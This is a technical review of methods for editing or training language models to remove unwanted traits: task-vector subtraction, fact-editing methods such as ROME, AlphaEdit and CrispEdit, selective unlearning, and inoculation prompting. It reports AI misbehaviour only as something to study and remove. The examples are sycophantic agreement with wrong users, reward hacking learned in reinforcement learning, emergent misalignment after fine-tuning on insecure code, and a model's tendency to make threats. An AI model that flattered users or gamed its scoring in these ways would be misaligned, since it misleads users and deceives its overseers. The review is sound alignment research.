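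Linearising the model helps because the effects of task vectors then add exactly, so one vector's effect on an input doesn't depend on which others are present. A vector can still change the model's outputs on another task's inputs, so linearity alone doesn't guarantee disentanglement.

A linear approximation of the network doesn't fully explain ordinary task arithmetic. When the researchers used ordinary task vectors in that approximation, accuracy after adding them on ViT-B/32 fell from 71.4% to 57.1%, so the nonlinear part of the network had been contributing to the accuracy.

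Jin, Hou and colleagues (2024) report in *Fine-Tuning Attention Modules Only* that linearised fine-tuning takes two to three times the computation of ordinary fine-tuning and makes the individual models less accurate. They suggest ordinary fine-tuning of only the attention matrices, which control how the network combines information from different parts of the input, because these behave more linearly than the network as a whole. In their runs on ViT-B/32, this gave 78.4% accuracy after the task vectors were added, compared with 76.3% for linearised fine-tuning and 70.0% for ordinary fine-tuning of the whole network.

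The ability to combine task vectors seems to come from pretraining. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues repeated the addition test with ViT-B/32 networks that started from random weights. The networks averaged 48.5% accuracy on their own tasks, but adding the eight vectors together gave only 5.5%, about the same as an untrained network's 5.3%. Linearising the networks didn't help.

### What it takes to leave an input unchanged

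In the linear approximation, subtracting λτ changes the output on x by −λ τ · ∇f(x). The output therefore stays the same only if

τ · ∇f(x) = 0

A model with many outputs has a gradient for each output, and the equation must hold for every gradient. *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under this approximation, one task's vector has no effect on a second task if and only if the equation holds on all of the second task's inputs.

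A large model has plenty of directions that satisfy the equation. Protecting 10,000 outputs imposes at most 10,000 equations on perhaps a billion weights. But ordinary training doesn't search for those directions. When gradient descent trains the linear approximation, the task vector is a weighted sum of the gradients of its training examples:

τ = β₁∇f(x₁) + β₂∇f(x₂) + …

The task vector's effect on a new input x is then a sum of terms βᵢ ∇f(xᵢ) · ∇f(x), one for each training example xᵢ. Training on one input affects another to the extent that their gradients overlap. If x is unlike every training example, all these terms may be close to zero.

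Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found evidence of this in CLIP. After they trained it to classify aerial photos, the mathematical components it used for the task were much stronger on aerial photos than on pictures of cars.

### Dispositions share their inputs with useful behaviour

Sycophancy does harm on the same inputs that require a model's useful skills. Suppose a student tells a chatbot that 17 × 6 is 112 and asks whether that is right. The correct answer is 102, so a good reply needs both arithmetic and a willingness to contradict the student.

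Weight disentanglement would require the flattery vector to have no effect on answers to mathematics questions, so subtracting it would leave the flattery in those answers. As with the chatbot's capitals, the developer needs to change one thing about an answer and preserve the rest, and the definition doesn't cover that.

This doesn't make the edit impossible. Consider a model with two weights, where w₁ is a general readiness to agree and w₂ is how much the arithmetic counts. A positive score means that the model agrees with the student:

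score when the student is right = 2w₁ + w₂

score when the student is wrong = 2w₁ − w₂

With both weights at 1, the score is 3 for students who are right and 1 for students who are wrong, so the model agrees with everyone. A developer gets a sycophancy vector by training a copy to agree with students who are wrong. One gradient step moves the copy's weights along (2, −1). Subtracting λ times this vector from the original weights lowers the score for wrong students by 5λ, but it also lowers the score for right students by 3λ because the gradients of the two scores have a positive dot product.

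At λ = 0.4, the scores are 1.8 for students who are right and −1 for those who are wrong, so the model responds correctly to both. At λ = 1.2, they are −0.6 and −5, so the model rejects correct answers too. The vector (1, −2) would have been safer, since (1, −2) · (2, 1) = 0 and subtracting it lowers only the score for students who are wrong. But to find it, the developer needs examples of students who are right as well as students who are wrong, to know which behaviour to protect.

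Steering experiments have shown this problem. *Playing Devil's Advocate* tested a standard method that finds a direction in a model's activations from pairs of sycophantic and honest answers. Steering with it reduced sycophancy in two models but also lowered their accuracy when the user was correct. Steering towards a doubting or scrutinising persona reduced sycophancy while maintaining that accuracy. Steering changes activations rather than weights, but these results show that a test using only mistaken users can miss this loss of accuracy.

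The CLIP results are therefore weak evidence about dispositions. Traffic signs and satellite photos look very different, so the gradients from training on them may overlap very little, whereas the two arithmetic questions differ by a single number and the model has to treat them in opposite ways.

### Cases where subtracting a trait worked

Subtracting a toxicity vector from GPT-2 worked, but the result is limited evidence that a disposition can be separated from useful behaviour. The control test used Wikipedia articles, where a model is unlikely to write anything toxic. A harder test would use text where toxicity and useful behaviour overlap, such as dialogue for an angry character or a discussion of a slur. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that strong subtraction can damage general abilities and that its effects may differ between demographic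 groups.

Plain subtraction was less successful on a larger model, Llama 2 7B. *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025) reports that subtracting the toxicity vector could not effectively reduce toxicity without harming other abilities, because the vector shared components with other task vectors. The paper removed from this vector what it had in common with the vectors of seven unrelated models, including ones trained on physics books and Roman novels. Subtracting the rest reduced toxicity and preserved accuracy on tests of reasoning and general knowledge.

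This shows that a developer can improve a trait vector before subtracting it. However, comparing the vector with unrelated models can only remove what it shares with those models. A vector trained on flattering answers to mathematics questions might contain mathematics that isn't in any physics book or novel. To remove it, the developer would have to include a model trained on honest answers to the same questions, which is close to contrasting two training runs.

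Hallucination is a better test of the overlapping-inputs argument. A summary can usefully rephrase its source and also include claims that aren't in it. The survey describes Elastic Weight Removal (Daheim et al., 2024), which trains a model on hallucinated outputs and subtracts the resulting task vector. It adjusts the subtraction for each weight according to an estimate of that weight's importance. This reduced unfaithful text while preserving the ability to rephrase. The useful ability and the unwanted trait appear in the same outputs, so overlap doesn't rule out partial separation. However, the method needed information about the weights that plain subtraction doesn't use.

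Sycophancy may be concentrated in a small part of the weights. In *Sycophancy Is Often a Single-Layer Phenomenon*, Noël studied eleven open models with 1 to 14 billion weights. In ten of them, shrinking the largest singular direction of a single weight matrix steadily reduced how often the model chose the sycophantic answer, and strengthening that direction induced sycophancy. This is good evidence that a weight edit can control the disposition. But a model that contradicted everyone would also choose the sycophantic answer less often, so the developer also needs to check how the edited model answers users who are right.

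Robot tasks can have different instructions but overlap in what they require. In *Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) worked with models that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. They trained a separate expert for each of ten skills, such as opening a drawer, and subtracted its task vector from a model that could do all ten. They then tested the robot on every skill in simulation.

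Subtracting the task vector at full strength suppressed the target skill in five cases and left the other skills partly working. In three cases, it failed to suppress the target skill. In the remaining two, it removed the target skill and all the others.

For the five more promising skills, Wang and colleagues tuned the strength of each edit and tested again from new starting positions. The edited models never succeeded at the target skill, but they kept only 52% of their original success rate on the other nine skills on average, ranging from 78% for the best edit to 4% for the worst. Every edit seriously harmed at least one other skill. On other sets of tasks, where skills shared movements or intermediate goals, they found no clean separation.

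Removing several skills was even harder. Subtracting two vectors together, at reduced strength, cut the success rate on the control skills to 10%, and subtracting three or more left the robot unable to do anything. These results fit the view that vectors interfere more when behaviours rely on the same abilities, but they come from one family of robot tasks and don't show how closely language models follow the same pattern.

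### Training vectors that interfere less

A developer can also train a task vector to satisfy τ · ∇f(x) = 0 on chosen inputs. Porrello, Buzzega and colleagues (2026), in *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature*, add a penalty for violating it. In the linear approximation, the average squared change that ατ causes on another task's inputs is

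α² τᵀGτ, where G is the average of ∇f(x)∇f(x)ᵀ over those inputs

For a model with several outputs, G also sums over them. Whoever holds the other task's data can compute G once and share it without sharing the data. For a model with a million weights, the full matrix would have a trillion entries, so the method approximates it layer by layer with smaller matrices.

On ViT-B/32, subtracting vectors trained this way cut average target accuracy to 3.4% and left ImageNet accuracy at 62.4%. Linearised fine-tuning without the penalty gave 9.3% and 60.5% in the same study. The penalty helped less when the researchers added vectors for six language tasks in a T5 model. Average accuracy was 78.7% with the penalty and 76.9% without it, while separately trained models reached 85.9%.

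These tests all used classification tasks with separate datasets, so extending their results to dispositions is an inference. The effect would depend heavily on the inputs used for G. If the inputs included students who were wrong, the penalty would tend to keep sycophancy out of the vector. If they included only students who were right, G would come from the gradient (2, 1), and a strong penalty would turn the vector towards (1, −2), the safer direction in the earlier example.

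That would work less well when a reply gives a correct answer but also flatters the user. The developer wants to keep the mathematics and change the tone of the same reply, so they would have to specify which parts of the output may change as well as which inputs to protect.

Liu and colleagues prove that, under the linear approximation, disentanglement holds if the model relies on different internal features for different tasks. If two tasks share a feature, the proof no longer applies, because a vector that changes this feature for one task will generally affect the other. They acknowledge that tasks rarely use entirely separate features in practice. Such separation seems especially unlikely for sycophancy, because a flattering answer and an honest one both depend on understanding the same question.

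As evidence for specialisation, they note that it would make certain columns of the weight matrices orthogonal, and that these columns are nearly orthogonal in CLIP. This is fairly weak evidence, because random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal too.

Their practical method encourages the columns of each weight update ΔW to be orthogonal by adding the penalty ‖ΔWᵀΔW − I‖² during fine-tuning, where I is the identity matrix. With ordinary fine-tuning of ViT-B/32, the penalty reduced target accuracy after negation from 25.05% to 18.55% at about the same ImageNet accuracy. With linearised fine-tuning, target accuracy after negation barely changed, from 11.47% to 11.39%.

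### Task vectors from reinforcement learning

Reward hacking usually develops during reinforcement learning, which produces task vectors that look different from those of ordinary fine-tuning. *Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li et al., 2026) compared published models trained in both ways. In the reinforcement-learning models with 7 billion weights, between 47 and 86% of the weights had barely changed, compared with 2 to 22% in similar models that learned from example answers. The reinforcement-learning updates were also nearly orthogonal to each other in almost every layer.

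Sparse, nearly orthogonal updates may not be easy to combine or separate. When Wu and colleagues merged two reinforcement-learning models, the merged model scored lower on GSM8K than the average of the two originals, whereas merging two models trained on example answers improved on their average.

Sparsity varies between models. *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (2026) studied three agents that started from the same Qwen model and specialised in coding, using tools and remembering long contexts. *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (McClendon, 2026) reports that training had changed between 3.2% and 54.3% of these agents' weights.

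McClendon trained two LoRA specialists from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, one on easy tasks involving everyday apps and the other on harder ones. About 65% of the weights they changed were changed in both, largely because LoRA spreads changes across whole matrices. Their task vectors still had a cosine similarity of only 0.06 to 0.10. The similarity was below 0.0001 for random adapters of the same shape and about 0.8 for two checkpoints from one run, so the specialists had learned a small shared component.

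Merging the separately trained models worked reasonably well. Two merged models completed 14.3% and 15.5% of the test tasks, compared with 16.1% for a model trained on both sets together and 6.6% for the original model. With 168 test tasks and one training run per model, the differences between the merged and jointly trained models are too small to be meaningful. But on a finer score that gave partial credit, the merged models scored lower, at about 0.45 compared with about 0.54 for the jointly trained model.

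Near-orthogonal vectors therefore merged badly in one study and fairly well in the other. The linear condition explains why the angle between two vectors isn't enough to predict interference. If τ₁ = (1, 0), τ₂ = (0, 1) and the output on some input is w₁ + w₂, the vectors are orthogonal but each one changes the output. Interference depends on the angle between a vector and the gradient on each input that the developer wants to protect. The average similarity between task vectors also didn't explain which edits caused damage in the robot experiments.

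Even if a developer found that a reward-hacking vector was orthogonal to a coding vector, they would still need to test the edited model. One direct test would use the same programming problems twice, once with a scoring flaw the model could exploit and once without. The edited model should stop exploiting the flaw in the first version and solve as many problems as before in the second.

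## Why edits to a model interfere with one another

Interference between task vectors is hard to trace because each vector changes weights throughout the network. Interference between edits to single facts is easier to trace. These edits usually change one matrix or a few, and a short calculation shows how much of a change meant for one fact will also apply to another.

### A layer as a memory

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) treats one weight matrix in a language model as a memory. When the model reads "The Space Needle is in the city of", a middle layer computes a list of numbers k, the key, at the last token of "Space Needle". The key represents the subject. The layer multiplies k by the matrix W to get a second list, the value v = Wk, and adds it to the model's activations. Later layers can use the value to predict "Seattle".

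To move the Space Needle to Paris, their method, ROME, first searches for a value v* that makes the model predict "Paris". It then changes W so that the key k* returns v*, with the smallest possible squared error on all other keys. This problem has an exact solution:

W_new = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

Here C is KKᵀ, where the columns of K are keys from ordinary text. The researchers estimated C from Wikipedia. Multiplying by C⁻¹ shifts the change towards directions that are rare among ordinary keys.

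ROME inserts one fact at a time. MEMIT, from Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, inserts thousands together and spreads the change over several layers. If K₁ holds the new keys and R the differences between the wanted values and the current ones, the change to one layer is

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

where C₀ is a multiple of the same Wikipedia statistic, and a larger multiple gives the old memories more weight. After 10,000 edits to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, the model gave the new answer to 96.7% of the edited questions. Its accuracy on unrelated facts barely moved, from 27.0% to 26.6%. When the researchers applied ROME to the same facts one after another, only 21.0% of the edits held and accuracy on unrelated facts fell to 0.9%.

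### How an edit leaks

The reason is easiest to see if every key has length 1 and C is left out. To change the value for key k₁ by an amount e, an editor adds the matrix e·k₁ᵀ to W. The values for k₁ and for some other key k₂ become

(W + e·k₁ᵀ)k₁ = Wk₁ + e

(W + e·k₁ᵀ)k₂ = Wk₂ + e(k₁ · k₂)

For keys of length 1, k₁ · k₂ is the cosine c of the angle between them. When c is 0.3, 30% of the edit also applies to the second fact.

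The editor can prevent this by replacing k₁ᵀ with uᵀ, where u · k₁ = 1 and u · k₂ = 0. The shortest such vector is

u = (k₁ − ck₂)/(1 − c²)

and its length is 1/√(1 − c²). At a cosine of 0.3 the edit has to be 1.05 times as large as before, which is a small price. At 0.95 it has to be 3.2 times as large, and any third key that nobody thought to protect then receives 3.2 times the leak it would have received from an ordinary edit at the same angle.

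Sometimes no such edit exists. Suppose k₁ = 0.6k₂ + 0.8k₃, and the editor wants to protect k₂ and k₃. Any change to W that has no effect on k₂ or k₃ also has no effect on k₁, because k₁ is a weighted sum of the other two. The same is true whenever k₁ is a weighted sum of the protected keys (that is, lies in their span). The editor then has to accept some damage or work in a different layer.

### Why repeated edits wear a model down

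Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, carried out this calculation for a long series of ROME edits. If edit i aims to change its own value by eᵢ, then after n edits the value for an unrelated key kⱼ has moved by

p(k₁, kⱼ)e₁ + p(k₂, kⱼ)e₂ + … + p(kₙ, kⱼ)eₙ

where p(kᵢ, kⱼ) = kᵢᵀC⁻¹kⱼ / kᵢᵀC⁻¹kᵢ. This plays the part of the cosine, but measures overlap after whitening, the rescaling that ICA also uses.

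Small leaks from many edits add up. If 10,000 edits each leak 1% of their size into some fact and all push its value the same way, the total is 100 times the size of a single edit. If they push in random directions, they mostly cancel, but the total is still typically about as large as one edit.

Hu and colleagues measured the overlap p between pairs of 128 subjects in eleven models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama 2 13B. They found some overlap in every layer of every model, with p close to zero for most pairs and very large for a few. They attribute this to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are almost at right angles. Within a model family, larger models had less overlap between subjects, so they should tolerate more edits.

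Hu and colleagues' most striking example is the Russian writers Vladimir Mayakovsky and Vladimir Bukovsky, whose overlap in the first layer was above 0.95 in four models. Editing that layer to change Mayakovsky's native language to French changed Bukovsky's too. "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1" also overlapped almost completely. Hu and colleagues suggest that such pairs are closely related pieces of knowledge. A simpler explanation seems to deserve at least as much weight. The key comes from the last token of the name, the names in each pair end in the same characters, and in the first layer little information from the rest of the name has reached that token. The usual editing methods work in later layers, where other pairs overlap.

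The paper calls superposition the fundamental reason that lifelong editing fails. Its derivation shows that overlapping keys cause interference within a layer, but the slow accumulation of that interference may not explain the whole failure. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, applied up to 1,000 ROME edits in sequence. At first nearly every new edit worked, but the model gradually lost earlier edits, neighbouring facts and skill at ordinary language tasks. Then, somewhere between 100 and 1,000 edits, a single edit crippled the model. After one of these disabling edits, the layer's weights were on average about 400 times as far from their original values as after a normal edit. The gradual loss looks like accumulated interference, but the sudden failure looks more like the result of one edit that was far too large.

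### Editing only in unused directions

If leakage comes from overlap with existing keys, an editor can try to move the weights only in directions that those keys don't use. AlphaEdit, from Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, does this with keys from 100,000 Wikipedia facts. It stacks them in a matrix K₀, finds the directions in which K₀K₀ᵀ is close to zero, and builds a projection P onto those directions. Any change of the form ΔP then satisfies

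(W + ΔP)K₀ ≈ WK₀

so the layer returns almost the same values for all 100,000 keys, however large Δ is in the remaining directions.

The two sides would be equal if the null space were exact. But there are many more keys than dimensions, and the eigenvalues are rarely zero in practice, so AlphaEdit treats a direction as unused if its eigenvalue is at most 0.01. It also protects earlier edits less strictly than the Wikipedia facts, by penalizing changes that disturb those edits.

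Fang and colleagues made 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, in batches of 100, using false statements from the CounterFact dataset. Afterwards the model preferred the new answer in 98.9% of cases, compared with 65.7% for MEMIT. Scores on six general language tests held steady up to 3,000 edits. But on prompts about unedited subjects similar to the edited ones, the share of correct preferences fell from 89.5% to 67.9%. The guarantee covers the sampled keys, and such a subject may have a key that the sample represents badly.

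*Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) reproduced these editing scores and then extended the experiments. The table shows how often each model preferred the new answer to the old one, so a model that chose at random would score about 50%.

| Model | Before editing | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 7.8% | 99.3% | 49.0% | 69.4% |
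| Llama 3.2 3B | 11.2% | 97.5% | 48.2% | 47.5% |
| GPT-2 XL | 22.1% | 99.5% | 49.2% | 48.5% |
| GPT-J | 15.7% | 99.8% | 48.3% | 97.8% |

All four models were close to chance at 5,000 edits, possibly because the edits had used up the free directions. GPT-J's recovery is strange, since another 5,000 edits shouldn't repair a broken model. Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether the recovery is an artefact of the evaluation.

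Two of their other results matter more for dispositions. Llama 3 8B's F1 score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from about 0.6 to near 0.1 by 10,000 edits. After about 5,000 edits, the same model also got much worse at a safety test that mixes dangerous requests with harmless ones that sound dangerous. The edits concerned facts and had nothing to do with refusals, but they still damaged a disposition that a developer wanted to keep.

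The method also failed on two newer models, Phi-3 and Gemma-2, even at 2,000 edits. Gemma-2 rescales the layer's output after applying the matrix, which breaks the assumption that a change to the matrix simply adds to the activations. The models that passed the probability tests often wrote incoherent text, and Suresh and Hariharan could not determine whether the editing or a fault in the published code caused this.

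### Protecting the output instead of the layer

AlphaEdit's constraint is stricter than it needs to be. A layer's values can change without any effect on what the model finally writes, if later layers ignore the difference. Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues (2026), in *CrispEdit*, therefore protect the model's performance on a reference set of text. They approximate the harm from a weight change Δ by

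½ΔᵀGΔ

where G measures how sharply the model's outputs, and the penalty on them, respond to each direction in the weights. It is close kin to the matrix G that Porrello and colleagues used for task vectors, and needs the same kind of layer-by-layer approximation. CrispEdit fine-tunes the model on the new facts but removes from every step the directions in which G is large.

Ikram and colleagues prove that, within one layer, every change AlphaEdit's exact constraint would allow also has zero penalty under G. The reverse isn't true, so CrispEdit can choose from more changes. They tested both methods with 3,000 edits to the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 8B, which originally scored 69.5% on MMLU and 73.5% on GSM8K. The model had to write out its answers, which is harder than choosing between two given answers.

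| Facts and method | Edits correct, with question-answering context | Edits correct, without it | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZsRE, AlphaEdit | 70.1% | 48.1% | 52.7% | 45.5% |
| ZsRE, CrispEdit | 80.5% | 57.4% | 69.5% | 76.0% |
| CounterFact, AlphaEdit | 74.9% | 50.5% | 47.4% | 37.5% |
| CounterFact, CrispEdit | 79.4% | 38.4% | 69.3% | 76.5% |
| WikiBigEdit, AlphaEdit | 72.9% | 73.9% | 58.5% | 58.0% |
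| WikiBigEdit, CrispEdit | 77.0% | 28.4% | 69.3% | 74.0% |

CrispEdit preserved general ability almost perfectly, but its edits were less dependable. Without the question-answering context, AlphaEdit did better than CrispEdit on two of the three datasets, by a wide margin on one of them. A version of CrispEdit that applies the edits in successive batches narrowed that gap.

AlphaEdit's losses here are also much larger than Fang and colleagues reported for the same number of edits. Ikram and colleagues explain that AlphaEdit's edits work only with a loose definition of "unused", which also allows some damage. The number of edits the method can withstand therefore depends on that setting as well as on the model.

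CrispEdit still worked at 10,000 ZsRE edits, and 100 reference texts were enough to preserve most general ability. But the protection depends on the inputs used to compute G, as it does with Porrello and colleagues' penalty. Ikram and colleagues used Wikipedia samples. A model's refusals of dangerous requests hardly affect how well it predicts Wikipedia, so a direction that controls refusals could look safe to change.

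### Finding a fact and choosing where to edit

The layer that ROME edits was chosen by causal tracing. This method adds noise to the subject of a sentence so that the model loses the answer, then restores the original activations one place at a time to see where this brings the answer back. It seems that the best place to edit a fact is where tracing finds it.

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether tracing results predict how well an edit works, using 652 facts that GPT-J knew. At the layer ROME normally edits, the correlation between the tracing result and the success of the edit was −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

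ROME succeeds in almost every layer except the last, which left little variation in its success for tracing to explain. But tracing also explained little for other editing methods, and for erasing a fact instead of replacing it. Across all these variants, it explained at most another 3.2% of the variation. Hase and colleagues suggest that information builds up gradually over many layers, so an edit in one layer can override what others contribute.

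They studied short factual sentences in models with at most 6 billion weights, and caution that other kinds of knowledge may behave differently. Still, the layer where sycophancy is most visible may not be the best layer to change. Likewise, Noël's success in controlling sycophancy by editing a single matrix doesn't show that the model keeps its sycophancy there.

### Two facts with one key

The hardest case for these methods is a pair of facts about the same subject. A language model processes text from left to right, so the key it computes at the end of "The Space Needle" is the same whether the sentence continues with the city or the architect. The cosine between the two facts' keys is therefore 1, and no choice of direction in the space of keys can separate them.

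*Disentangling Knowledge Representations for Large Language Model Editing* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in a test of 1,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, four existing methods, including ROME and AlphaEdit, all disturbed other facts about the edited subject more than facts about unrelated subjects. For example, editing the name of the US president could disturb the model's knowledge of the country's capital.

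Their method, DiKE, separates the two facts on the output side. Before any editing, it trains a small network to split the representation of a subject into a part related to the fact in question and a part that carries everything else. The training data include other facts about the same subject, and the second part has to be sufficient to predict them. DiKE then looks for a new value by changing only the related part, and adjusts MEMIT's update:

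Δ_DiKE = (W₃ᵀW₃ + I)⁻¹ Δ_MEMIT

The "everything else" part receives the subject through the matrix W₃. If W₃ scales a direction by 3, the formula shrinks the change along that direction to a tenth of its size, since 1/(3² + 1) = 0.1. The change stays the same along any direction that W₃ maps to zero.

In tests on three models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights, DiKE preserved other facts about the subject substantially better than competing methods did, and its edits worked about as well as theirs. So sharing a key doesn't make separation impossible. But DiKE had to learn the split from examples of what to preserve, and the identifiability theorems also require extra information of this kind.

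### From facts to dispositions

Changing a fact requires an edit at only a few keys, but a disposition such as flattery can appear in answers to almost any question, so its keys may be spread over much of the space. Suppose a layer has 1,000 dimensions and the protected keys span 950 of them. An edit confined to the other 50 can set separate values for at most 50 independent keys. That is enough for one fact, but not for a disposition that needs a different correction in each of several hundred independent contexts.

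Removing a disposition may not take so many corrections. If the same change e would remove the flattery everywhere, the editor needs only one vector u, with u · k = 1 for every flattering context and u · k = 0 for every protected one. Such a vector can exist if the flattering contexts share some component that the protected ones lack. In some models, single directions influence refusal and sycophancy, which gives a reason to hope that flattering contexts share such a component.

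The obvious candidate for a shared component is a signal that the user has said something wrong, but the model also needs that signal to correct the user. Flattery and correction would then share a key, as the Space Needle's city and architect do, and protecting that key would also protect the flattery. This is the same gap as in weight disentanglement, and a method like DiKE looks like a better template for closing it than a null-space projection. Fang and colleagues suggest applying their projection to safety, and Ikram and colleagues mention harmful output and response style, but both leave these applications to future work.

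Research on unlearning comes closer to a direct test. In *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective [Progress Report]*, researchers trained a model to forget that the capital of France is Paris. The model also forgot that the capital of Italy is Rome, about 75% as strongly. The effect barely appeared in languages with other alphabets, so the researchers suspect that the model was mostly forgetting the English word "capital".

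Their remedy, disruption masking, compares two gradients for every weight, one from the material to forget and one from material to retain. It changes a weight only if both gradients would move it in the same direction. If forgetting would move two weights by (−3, +2) and retaining would move them by (−1, −1), only the first weight changes. In their tests, this worked better than making the two gradients orthogonal. When combined with a technique that repeatedly trains a copy of the model to recover the forgotten material, disruption masking outperformed the best earlier method they tested by 40%.

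The researchers' larger aim is to remove tendencies such as deceptiveness, sycophancy and cruelty. They warn that tendencies may be harder than facts to separate from general abilities. The argument about keys makes this plausible, but the progress report describes it as a potential problem and includes no experiment comparing tendencies with facts.

In the discussion below the report, one of the researchers described an early trial on a tendency to make threats. The baseline quickly disrupted ordinary text prediction, while the selective method did much less damage. Deliberate retraining could still bring the threats back, though slightly less easily than before. This is mildly encouraging about removing a tendency, but without a matching trial on facts, it can't show whether tendencies or facts are harder to remove.

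A commenter also questioned whether "unlearning" is the right idea for a tendency. A model could lose a fact, whereas a tendency to threaten people depends on what the model does with things it still knows. The commenter proposed ordinary training that penalises the behaviour, and the researcher agreed that simple unlearning methods are nearly the same thing. On that view, selectivity is still useful, because a penalty that changes fewer unrelated weights should do less harm to the rest of the model.

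## Interventions during training that keep a trait out

The methods so far edit a model that already has the unwanted trait. A developer who expects the trait can instead change the training so that the model learns less of it, which avoids having to separate the trait from the rest of a finished update. The developer still has to supply information about which trait is unwanted, and the methods below differ mainly in the form of that information.

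### Asking for the trait during training

In inoculation prompting, Tan and colleagues add a short system prompt asking for the unwanted trait to the training examples and leave the answers unchanged. They fine-tune the model as usual, then use it without that prompt.

They tested this on data much like the French chatbot's. They took problems from GSM8K and had a language model rewrite the worked solutions in Spanish and in capital letters. After training on these solutions, GPT-4.1 also used Spanish and capitals on unrelated chat requests. When the training examples included the prompt "You always speak in Spanish", the model almost never wrote in Spanish on those requests, but it still often used capitals. With "You always capitalize your responses", it wrote in Spanish and hardly ever used capitals.

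A one-sentence prompt determined which of two traits the model kept, even though the two always appeared together in the examples. However, GPT-4.1 also learned to write in capital letters less strongly when the prompt asked for Spanish. Tan and colleagues could not explain this loss, which did not occur in Qwen2.5-7B.

The prompt can also name a trait that the examples never openly display. Fine-tuning on insecure code caused far less emergent misalignment when "You are a malicious, evil assistant" preceded the examples, and the model still wrote insecure code without the prompt. The same sentence also reduced emergent misalignment from training on examples of reward hacking and of odd tastes in art and music.

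Tan and colleagues propose that the prompt makes the trait less surprising, which reduces the pressure to change the model's behaviour everywhere. The training penalty could produce this effect. Suppose the model only has to choose between capitals and lower case, and gives capitals a probability of p. A training answer in capitals then raises the log-odds of capitals in proportion to 1 − p. If the prompt raises p from, say, 0.01 to 0.95, then 1 − p falls from 0.99 to 0.05, and the push towards capitals weakens accordingly. Spanish is still as improbable as before, so the push towards Spanish stays strong.

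Several results fit this account. A prompt that mentioned writing code but not the flaws in it failed to reduce emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues also taught Qwen that an assistant called Bob speaks Spanish and one called Alice writes in capitals. Training with the prompt "You are Bob" then kept Spanish out about as well as asking for Spanish did, though "You are Alice" was weaker than asking for capitals. Wichers and colleagues, who developed the method independently, also in 2025, found that a prompt's effect in training depends on how strongly it brings out the trait beforehand. In one of their tests, the training favoured playful, brief answers. When the training prompt asked for brevity, the model still learned almost all of the playfulness but almost none of the brevity.

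Wichers and colleagues also found that a prompt can be too strong. If 70% of the training answers are in capitals but the prompt makes the model write capitals 95% of the time, the average push toward capitals is 0.70 − 0.95 = −0.25, so training makes capitals less likely than before. That would not matter for capitals, but it could matter for a trait like caution, where too little is also a fault.

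### Inoculating only some of the examples

When every training example has the same inoculation prompt, the data don't show which traits should remain once the prompt is gone. Dymkiewicz and colleagues trace two problems to this. The wanted trait can weaken under ordinary prompts, because the model never saw it without that prompt. The unwanted trait can also leak, appearing under prompts that don't ask for it. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports a similar leak with a learned token in place of an English description. Negating the prompt, or replacing the token with English synonyms, often still brought out the misaligned behaviour.

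Dymkiewicz and colleagues' remedy, stratified inoculation prompting, requires a few clean examples, such as French answers in lower case. Repeating these examples raises their share of the training set from 5% to 25%. Their prompts vary but never request capitals, and include ordinary instructions, irrelevant statements and negations of the inoculation prompt. All other examples keep the inoculation prompt. The prompt therefore varies with the capitals, while every answer is in French. The identifiability theorems require this kind of contrast, although none of them covers this procedure.

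The researchers tested six pairs of traits in models with 7 to 70 billion weights. One pair was French and capitals, and another was self-introduction and sycophancy. The stratified method reduced leakage in all six cases compared with inoculating everything, and it kept more of the wanted trait on average. Under a standard prompt, the unwanted trait was about as rare as in a model trained entirely on clean answers. Over a wider range of prompts, it leaked somewhat more than in that model, which had seen 20 times as many different clean examples.

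Training on only the clean 5% of the data taught the model much less of the wanted trait. Repeating those examples to fill the whole training run taught more of it, but also lowered the quality of the answers.

Repetition doesn't explain the method's advantage either. When Dymkiewicz and colleagues repeated the clean examples just as often but with the inoculation prompt, the results were worse on both traits. The clean examples also have to show the wanted trait. In the French case, replacing them with answers that were neither French nor capitalised left the model using little more French than before training.

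For sycophancy, somebody has to pick out the honest answers, and will make mistakes. Flattering answers in the clean set raise leakage substantially, whereas inoculating an honest answer by accident does little harm. It can even help, because the inoculation prompt then brings out the unwanted trait less often. A developer should therefore inoculate every doubtful example and keep only the most clearly honest ones in the clean set. Even a clean set of 1% reduced leakage when it was repeated often.

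### Supplying the trait with an adapter

Inoculation prompting needs a prompt that can bring out the trait, which rules out anything the model refuses to do or can't yet do. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, replace the prompt with a LoRA adapter. They first train the adapter on examples that show only the unwanted trait. They then freeze it and train a second adapter alongside it on the mixed data. During this stage, each adapted weight matrix is

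W₀ + ΔW_trait + ΔW_task

and only the last term can change. Afterwards they discard ΔW_trait. This avoids having to split a finished update, because the developer fixes the unwanted part before training on the mixed data and lets those data determine the rest. This gives a clean result only to the extent that the frozen adapter contains the trait and nothing useful.

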